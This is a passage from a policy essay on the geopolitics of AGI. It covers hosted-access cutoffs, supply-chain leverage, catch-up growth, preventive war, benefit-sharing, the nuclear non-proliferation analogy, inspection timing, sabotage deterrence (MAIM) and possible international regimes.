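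A contract can't override an export order. The host country might claim damages, but it wouldn't regain access to the model. Lobbying might shorten a cutoff, though Anthropic already had strong reasons to lobby in June, and its foreign partners still waited longest. The promise is therefore most useful in a commercial dispute, such as one over scarce compute, and least useful when officials believe foreign users are dangerous. Leicht accepts in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that economic ties are enough only while AI remains mainly civilian.

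For restricted models such as Mythos, Leicht thinks host countries would also have to meet shared security standards, including limits on ties to China. Reed cited a report in Wired that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration accused of such ties. SK Telecom belongs to the same business group as SK Hynix, one of the main suppliers of memory for AI chips. If the report is right, that connection did not protect SK Telecom's access.

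A data centre could be worth more to its host country than a promise of continued access to foreign AI. A contract might let the host government take over some of the chips if access stopped, and use them to run an open-weight model. Hospitals and tax offices that had tested the switch in advance would then fall back to AI that was several months behind, instead of losing AI altogether. The US government could stop further chip deliveries, but the installed chips would keep working for years.

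### Holding on to bottlenecks

Leicht also wants middle powers to keep and extend their control over things that AI companies can't easily replace, such as ASML's machines and South Korean memory. Other capabilities would become more important after AGI, because an AI that designs a drug or a robot still needs someone to test the drug and build the robot. A government that wants this leverage has to stop foreign buyers from acquiring the companies that provide it before everyone realises how valuable they are.

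This leverage is hard to use. The United States can switch off a hosted model within hours, while a Dutch refusal to sell new lithography machines would mostly affect chip factories that haven't opened yet. Withholding maintenance would hurt sooner, but ASML relies on American parts, so Washington could retaliate. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance warns that a country may be able to use such a threat only once before its customers look for other suppliers.

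In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, Farrell (2026) objects more broadly that when one country strengthens its hold over a supply chain, others feel less secure and do the same, until everyone is worse off. ASML is already in the middle of such a contest. A bill in Congress would bar it from selling even its older machines to China, and China might respond by withholding rare-earth metals. Farrell's argument is a good reason not to make threats lightly, but it doesn't justify the Netherlands giving up its bottleneck while larger powers keep theirs.

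### Poorer countries and catch-up growth

Most poorer countries have no chip-equipment maker like ASML and little spare electricity. The best historical evidence on how technology spreads to such countries comes from the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They found that the delay before a technology reaches poor countries has shrunk greatly, to about six years for the internet. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use a technology after it arrives has widened. They attribute much of the divergence in incomes between rich and poor countries to late arrival in the nineteenth century and to less intensive use in the twentieth.

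Hosted AGI could arrive almost immediately wherever people have phones and no government forbids access. Poor countries have tended to use new technologies less intensively than rich ones, and it is much less certain that AGI would change this. It could supply the engineers, doctors and managers that poor countries lack, and help with its own installation. But firms would have to pay for compute at world prices and would still need reliable electricity. Much of the work in poor countries is physical, so they would benefit less from a system that only does office work. So far, use of today's AI has grown faster in the Global North than in the South, as the old pattern would predict.

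Economists often study automation with a model in which each task goes to either a machine or a person. In the simple version that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply to AI, output is

*Y = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)*

where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers and *f* is the share of tasks that machines do. Doubling the number of machines raises output by 41% if machines do half the tasks, by 87% if they do nine-tenths, and by 100% if they do everything. The extra output can buy more machines, so growth speeds up as *f* rises.

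A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. If wages in a poor country are a tenth of those in a rich one and machines cost the same in both, machine costs must fall a further tenfold, which takes about 3.3 halvings, before firms in the poor country automate the same task. If costs halve every three years, the delay is ten years. Suppose growth in the rich country then jumps from 2% to 18% a year, roughly what Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculate for a fully automated economy, and the poor country makes the same jump ten years later. The ratio of rich-country to poor-country income grows 4.3-fold in those ten years and then stops growing. If machine costs halved every year, the delay would be 3.3 years and the ratio would grow only 1.6-fold.

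In this model, poor countries always catch up in growth rates, though not in income. Comin and Mestieri's evidence suggests this is too optimistic, because many countries never used earlier technologies as intensively as the leading countries did.

Another objection is that automation may remove the usual route out of poverty. South Korea and China first exported goods that cheap labour could make, then used the earnings to buy better machines and learn more difficult industries. If a robot in Ohio can sew a shirt for less than a worker in Bangladesh, no company needs to build a factory in Bangladesh. Office work could be automated first. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and similar outsourced services, and AGI could do much of that work without robots.

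How these countries fare depends heavily on how soon good robots follow AGI. If AGI could do office work but not physical work, manual labour would become relatively scarce, and countries with many young workers might attract factories. Vietnam or Mexico would probably gain more from this than Mali, because they already have ports, suppliers and trained staff. If good robots arrived within a few years of AGI, even Vietnam would have little time to benefit.

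### Would a state that is falling behind strike first?

Leicht's prediction that states on "death ground" might attack has some support in theory. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 15 worth of damage to each. The weaker state has a 40% chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 25 to it (40 minus 15). After its rival gets AGI, that chance would fall to 5%, and the weaker state would have to accept almost any terms. The rival would rather promise it 25 than fight, but nothing would force the rival to keep that promise once it had AGI. James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this inability to make binding promises can cause a war that both sides would prefer to avoid.

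The first of Leicht's two historical examples is Germany, which in 1914 "willfully escalated tensions" out of fear of Russia's growing army. There is good evidence of the fear. Russia planned to complete a large military expansion by 1917, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, urged a preventive war while Germany could still win. But historians have long disputed whether the escalation was willful. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders deliberately brought about the war. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility across several governments, and other scholars think Berlin hoped for a short Austrian war against Serbia that Russia would stay out of.

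Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is a weaker example. Leicht attributes it to a build-up of Egyptian military capabilities, but historians mostly explain it by the crisis of the preceding three weeks, when Egypt moved its army into Sinai, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack, but Israel was responding to troops on its border more than to a slow change in the balance of power. Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt fits better, because Israeli leaders feared what Egypt could do once it had learned to use the weapons from a large new arms deal with the Soviet bloc.

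A recent case is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which *The Age of Strategic Exclusion* (Gill-Tiney, 2026) explains partly as an attempt to stop Ukraine from integrating further with the West. In all these cases the attacker expected to win against an enemy it could reach. Brazil or Italy couldn't expect that in a war with the United States. The danger of such an attack is greater between great powers, or between hostile neighbours if a great power gives AGI to one of them.

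Sabotage takes fewer resources than war and is easier to deny, but a middle power that depends on American protection would risk a lot if anyone found out. Most countries are much more likely to align with a country that has a frontier developer. The Emirates accepted American conditions on their technology without any threat of force. Others may look for alternatives. Within a week of the June order, The News International reported that French and German intelligence agencies were partnering with European companies.

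### Promises to share the benefits

A leader could reduce others' incentive to attack it by sharing its gains from AGI, if they believed it would keep its word. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies legally commit in advance to giving away part of any extreme profits. If a company earned $5 trillion a year and had promised 20% of everything above $1 trillion, it would pay $800 billion, or about $100 for every person in the world, which would be a large sum in Malawi but not in Germany. Money also wouldn't address a country's worries about military weakness or dependence.

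Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance discusses sharing access instead. The United States would promise other countries access to frontier AI for particular purposes, and those countries would accept commitments on safety and security in return. Such deals would be hard to reach because many governments don't trust American assurances, and poorer countries often have nothing to offer that the United States wants and tend to worry more about jobs than about catastrophes. Philanthropic organisations have begun arranging smaller deals between American developers and poorer countries, but it is unclear whether these can grow into anything larger.

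A leading country would have some selfish reasons to keep its promises. It would still need foreign materials and factories for a while, and countries that benefited would be less likely to steal weights or help its rivals. Companies can also make such promises easily now, while none of them expects to be the one that has to pay. But these reasons would weaken just as the promises became expensive to keep. If robots replaced foreign factories, the leading country would need its partners less, and a new government might see no point in paying for its predecessor's commitments.

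International sharing can fall short when supply is scarce, as it did with Covid-19 vaccines. COVAX, the international distribution scheme, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered fewer than one billion. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India restricted exports when its own epidemic worsened. The compute needed to run AGI could be just as scarce in the first years, when a delay in access would matter most.

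A promise is more credible if the leader hands something over before it has won. It would be harder to take back shares in a developer, chips on the recipient's soil or a copy of the weights in a jointly guarded data centre than to withhold a future payment. But chips and weights could also help the recipient catch up or build weapons, so a leader would be least willing to hand those over.

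## How AGI differs from nuclear weapons as a proliferation problem

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most countries promised never to build nuclear weapons. In return, they kept a right to civil nuclear technology, which other governments shared with them. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than experts predicted in the 1960s, so people who want to keep AGI from spreading often treat the nuclear rules as a model. Whether the model fits AGI depends on why so few countries built nuclear weapons.

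In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that ten might have them by 1970, and that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers (*The President's News Conference*). Today there are nine, with about 12,187 warheads in total, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Carl Robichaud's *the puzzle of non proliferation*, in Asterisk, describes a secret study from a month before Kennedy spoke. It named eight countries that might get the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only four of them built one, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six bombs.

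The pessimists had a good reason for their forecasts. Early in 1949, American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb by mid-1953 and thought 1950 was the earliest possible date, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of it, and Soviet scientists largely copied the design. Historians usually estimate that spying saved them a year or two. But spying couldn't supply uranium, and the search for enough ore limited the project's speed as much as anything else did.

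### Supply, demand and collusion

The first explanation for why the bomb spread so little is that the uranium or plutonium it needs is hard to make. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, while most power reactors need 3% to 5% and a weapon needs around 90%. Plutonium, the alternative, forms inside reactors and can be separated from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. Few countries could make these materials in the early decades, and those that could were free to refuse to help others. Matthew Kroenig argued in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) that countries were much more likely to get nuclear weapons if they received sensitive nuclear help, as Israel did from France and Pakistan did from China.

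But many countries that could have made the materials for a bomb never built one. By Robichaud's count, two dozen still keep some of the necessary capability as a hedge. The physicist R. Scott Kemp has argued that even a country of modest means can develop gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with little foreign help. So a theory based on supply doesn't explain why Japan and Germany have no nuclear weapons of their own.

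Theories about why states want nuclear weapons explain this better. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan described three motives. A state may want the bomb for security, usually because a rival has it, as Pakistan did after India's 1974 test. Politicians, scientists or officers may want it for their own purposes at home, which Sagan thought explained India's test better than any new threat did. A state may also want the bomb as a symbol, as France did in the 1950s, or give it up because respectable countries don't have it. Security guarantees weaken the first motive. The United States promised to defend its allies if they went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc.

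The third explanation is that the two superpowers colluded. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made this case in 2015. Suppose that arming an ally benefits a superpower by 3 and harms its rival by 5. If both arm an ally, each ends up 2 worse off, so both would prefer that neither did. Either could still gain 3 by cheating, so the arrangement lasts only if each can see what the other is doing. Francis Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition*, from the same year, describes how Washington used guarantees, sanctions and even threats of force to keep the bomb from friends as well as enemies, and ranks this effort among the main aims of American policy in the Cold War.

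The explanations overlap, because a single case can involve a supplier, a worried buyer and a superpower willing to put pressure on both. In the 1970s South Korea wanted its own bomb because it doubted that American troops would stay, and it planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withdraw its support from South Korea, and the sale collapsed.

### The treaty's bargain

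The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get the bomb, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire it and accept IAEA inspections. In return, all members may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with technical help.

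This arrangement was weak at first. France and China stayed out until 1992, India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Governments strengthened it in response to setbacks. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporters agreed on a list of items they would sell only under inspection. After inspectors found a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA wrote stricter rules, which about 140 countries have accepted. Some states also used force. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants.

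The bargain is now under strain. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the members' conference in May deadlocked over Iran, the third in a row to fail over a regional dispute. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, reports that six months later the members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. SIPRI finds that the nine nuclear states are relying more on their weapons. Even so, no country has joined them since North Korea's first test in 2006.

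### Six conditions

Together, these explanations suggest six conditions that made the bomb easier to contain. AGI meets some of them partly and others hardly at all.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce, detectable input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, though a given capability needs fewer every year |
| Civil use separable from military use | Mostly, if a country imports its reactor fuel | Hardly, since one model can do both |
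| Little commercial demand | Nobody sells bombs, and nuclear power is a limited market | Almost every firm would want it |
| No cheap copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
| Leading powers share an interest | Both superpowers wanted few nuclear states | The United States is trying to keep China behind |
| States own it from the start | Yes | Companies build it and sell it to the public |

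Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) suggests that governments may find AI's hardware easier to regulate than nuclear infrastructure, because only a few companies can make the best chips. Uranium ore, by contrast, exists in many countries. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, whereas an enrichment plant can be built under a mountain, as Iran did at Fordow.

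Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, are much more doubtful. They describe the nuclear rules as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can do without. Smugglers already get chips past American controls, Chinese companies can learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

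The point about algorithms is the hardest to answer, because better methods can reduce the compute needed for a given capability, while physics keeps the plutonium needed for a bomb nearly constant. If the compute needed fell 2.8-fold a year, as in the MIT estimate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 580 of the same chips in five years. A control on that capability would have to cover ever smaller data centres, which is one reason Toner expects such controls only to buy time. But plutonium stays usable for generations, whereas an AI chip is outdated within several years, so a country that loses its supply of new chips falls behind even if it starts with a large stock.

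### Power stations, customers and companies

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes makes non-proliferation much easier, and that AI has no such line. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The United States has energy agreements with nearly 50 countries on roughly this basis.

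The line between civilian and weapons programs is less sharp for a country that makes its own nuclear fuel. By the standard formula, enriching natural uranium to 4% takes about three-quarters of the work of enriching it to 90%, because most of the unwanted material is gone by then. The NPT doesn't forbid members to enrich, and Robichaud warns that a patient state could stay within the rules until it was "a screw's turn" from a weapon.

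An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but no comparable measurement can show whether a model will be used to plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its military and civil uses are so alike and so mixed that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

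Vaynman and Volpe therefore want the leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from rich markets. This could work for suppliers that want to be seen complying, but it looks weaker against an army that wants to hide its military AI, because the army could run an ordinary civilian model.

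Hosted access is another way to share AGI's benefits without sharing the technology, much like selling reactor fuel instead of an enrichment plant. But a provider can cut off hosted access within hours, while a typical power reactor needs new fuel only every 18 to 24 months and a country can store a spare load. Countries therefore have more reason to want their own AGI than their own enrichment plants.

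Commercial demand would make any restriction harder to maintain. Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, yet even that limited market made exporters careless. France agreed in the 1970s to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, and backed out only under heavy American pressure. The market for AGI would include almost every office in the world. At a 1963 news conference, Kennedy defended CoCom, the Western system of export controls against the Soviet bloc, but admitted that there was "pressure always to dilute this list". A weaker arrangement replaced CoCom after the Cold War.

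Private ownership of AI makes its proliferation harder to control in one way and easier in another. Nuclear weapons never spread to businesses and schools, so nuclear policy had no equivalent of diffusion within a country, whereas AI companies already serve more than a billion people. However, a government can fine a company or ban its exports much more easily than it can do either to another state. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this could make cooperation on AI easier than it was on nuclear weapons while companies lead. They expect states to become more involved once governments see how powerful the technology is, and the US government's directive to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that this has started.

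### What copying changes

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who helped build Pakistan's bomb, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company and later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya paid for designs and thousands of parts but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Stolen model weights, by contrast, work as soon as the thief has chips to run them. The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

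Copying also makes it much harder to check that a country has given up AGI than that it has given up nuclear weapons. When South Africa revealed that it had dismantled its bombs, inspectors could compare its records of uranium production with the material it still had. A government that promised to delete a model could keep a copy on a hidden drive, and inspectors couldn't show that no copy existed, even if they could count the government's chips.

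Secrecy is a closer parallel. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish the idea of a plutonium bomb, much as AI companies now keep their methods secret. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a weapon. The attack on Hiroshima then revealed the most important fact, that a bomb would work. Every competitor would likewise learn from the first public AGI that AGI is possible.

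### The second-ranked power

Coe and Vaynman's theory points to a difference that comparisons of uranium and chips can miss, which is whether the second-strongest power supports the controls. The Soviet Union, the second nuclear power, helped run the nonproliferation system, whereas China, which has the second-strongest AI industry, is the main target of American controls. Today's chip policy therefore resembles CoCom more than the NPT, since one side is using it to stay ahead of the other, which has strong reason to undermine it.

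The superpowers were also able to cooperate because neither expected to lose the lead by doing so. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other whatever happened in other countries. If Washington and Beijing each believe that AGI might settle which of them dominates, an agreement that freezes their present positions will look like defeat to whichever is behind. They still share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, and China's Ministry of Commerce gave that risk as a reason for its proposed export controls. But that interest supports a much narrower agreement than the one that kept the bomb from West Germany and Poland.

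### An old bomb still works

A bomb built to the 1945 Nagasaki design would still deter an invasion today. Horowitz and Kahn call the value of nuclear weapons binary because it depends mainly on whether a state has them at all. They think AI's value is continuous, more like that of engines or aircraft carriers, so how good a country's model is matters more than whether it has one.

If a country has 200 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, the remaining ten could still destroy ten cities, so its enemy gains little by building more warheads. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think these diminishing returns helped the superpowers agree on limits. AI may not have similar diminishing returns. As long as models keep improving, a country that has caught up will need a new model the next year to keep its position.

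If the danger lies in competition between states, a leak of last year's AGI would matter less than a leak of last year's bomb design. But the leading state can never stop guarding against leaks, because it has to protect each new model as carefully as the last.

Some AI capabilities, though, are more like nuclear weapons. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen stays dangerous after better models appear, and one copy is enough to do harm. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage, in which case simply having it would matter most. So controls modelled on nuclear ones make more sense for a few specific abilities, and perhaps for the first system that could give its creator such an advantage, than for AI that does a company's accounts.

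### Could inspectors catch a violation in time?

An inspection system works only if

*time to detect + time to respond < time to break out*

where breakout is the moment when a cheat has gained something that others can no longer undo. The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, which would have left time for inspectors to notice and for other governments to act.

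An AI agreement could leave much less time to detect cheating than a nuclear one. Suppose it forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, and a country with a million chips secretly uses a tenth of them for a forbidden run. If these are Nvidia H100s working at 40% of their top speed, the run takes 29 days. Inspectors who came every three months could easily miss it. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same result 2.8-fold over the next year, the same chips could then produce it in about ten days. The country could also avoid attention by running more slowly on fewer chips or splitting the work between sites.

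To help inspectors, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a register that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre. Large training runs might also require digital keys from several governments, much as launching a nuclear weapon often takes two people. But rivals would trust such a system only if they could examine how it worked, and in doing so they may also learn how to interfere with it.

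A government can let inspectors count its missiles without making the missiles less useful, but if it reveals the software flaws its AI has found, the other side can repair them. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side often expose the other to attack.

Countries usually keep agreements partly because they expect others to retaliate later if they cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that one successful violation of an AI treaty might give the cheating country so much power that no other country could retaliate.

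### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang applied two ideas from nuclear strategy to AI. They proposed non-proliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and developers would protect their weights and build safeguards into their models. They expected deterrence between great powers. A state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was about to gain an overwhelming lead, so no state could safely try for one. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

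*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip factories. Each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to stop it. The paper cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyberattacks on North Korea.

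Nazi Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea had only a small arsenal. China's first bomb is a better test of how great powers behave. The Kennedy administration considered attacking the Chinese programme and sounded out Moscow about joint action. In 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb the following month. Both superpowers had the means and a strong motive to stop China, but neither did. Leaders might be more willing to act against AGI if they feared it more, but attacking a data centre in a country that already has nuclear weapons would be far riskier.

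Sabotage may also delay an AI project less than a nuclear one. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which Iran had to replace. A developer whose training run fails can restart from the last saved copy of the weights, as long as the attacker hasn't corrupted that too. To cause a long delay, a saboteur would probably have to destroy the chips, which is hard to do secretly.

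Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with mutual destruction. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack clearly crosses a red line, but nobody has defined the equivalent for AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* tests MAIM against the usual conditions for deterrence, such as a red line that both sides understand and a credible threat to impose costs, and finds that it doesn't meet them in its current form. The timing also differs, because a state can still retaliate once nuclear missiles are on their way, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. A nervous government would therefore have reason to act early, on poor evidence.

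*Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. MAIM would probably also be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would let a project succeed with less equipment for a saboteur to find.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone approves of it, and that the right measures could make it more stable. This is a good argument for agreeing on red lines and keeping communication channels open, but it doesn't show that the threat would stop anyone from building AGI. If states sabotaged each other's data centres and AGI arrived anyway, the outcome would be worse than either side of this debate wants.

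### Three international regimes

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the ways in which states could govern AI that shifts the balance of power. Leaving aside domination by whoever gets ahead, they consider three regimes, summarised here:

| | Non-proliferation ("NPT+") | Verifiable limits | International monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the most advanced AI | A few great powers | Any state, within agreed limits | One international body |
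| What others must check | Trade in chips, and states outside the club | How everyone uses large amounts of compute | Whether anyone else has large amounts of compute |
| Precedent | The NPT | None that clearly binds great powers | A failed American plan of 1946 |
| Main weakness | Members of the club can still race each other | Cheating may be too hard to detect | Whoever captures the body could dominate the rest |

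Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ is the most feasible option. It would limit advanced AI to a few states, set norms for how those states use it, and compensate other states, perhaps with hosted access. Great powers like rules that preserve their position, and they would have to reveal relatively little to one another. The usual problems are that exporters want to sell, excluded states resent the rules, and great powers overlook violations by friendly states. NPT+ also depends on the risks levelling off. If each member can always gain by building a more powerful and less well-tested system, limiting membership would reduce the danger but not remove it.

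Limits that also bind the great powers would deal with this, but the historical record is not encouraging. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, there is no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They banned biological weapons in 1972, but those weapons were hard to control and added little to a nuclear arsenal. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The closest to an exception may be the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, under which each side inspected the other's bases. But both countries kept other missiles that could hit the same targets, and it is hard to say what could substitute for AGI.

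The idea of a monopoly goes back to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which an American committee wrote in 1946. The committee decided that inspections alone could never provide security, because inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work in every country. It proposed that an international authority control the dangerous activities itself, including uranium mines. Any unauthorised mine or enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. An AI version would put the largest concentrations of chips under one body, so inspectors would only have to look for large concentrations outside its control.

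Neither Truman nor Stalin was willing to give up the bomb, and the 1946 plan for international control failed. An international AI monopoly would face the same distrust, and would also have to take something valuable from existing companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues see one advantage over 1946. If large AI projects keep getting more efficient with size, a joint project by, say, the United States and the European Union might get so far ahead that others stopped trying to compete. It could put its data centres somewhere exposed, so that any great power could disable them if the project misbehaved. But a China shut out of the project would hardly see it as international. And if fairly modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, being far ahead wouldn't be enough, and the project would need inspectors everywhere.

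Horowitz and Kahn prefer to regulate AI through bodies like those that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Such bodies suit most civil uses better than a copy of the IAEA would. But they do little about a military race, because armed forces are usually exempt from civil standards and have the strongest reasons to ignore them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is too early to choose among the three regimes, and recommend work that would help with any of them, especially tracking advanced chips and checking who buys them. Robichaud is encouraged that the nuclear rules grew stricter over about three decades, mostly after events such as India's nuclear test frightened governments into acting. An AI agreement could start weak too, but if the first serious warning came during a takeoff, governments might have only months to strengthen it.
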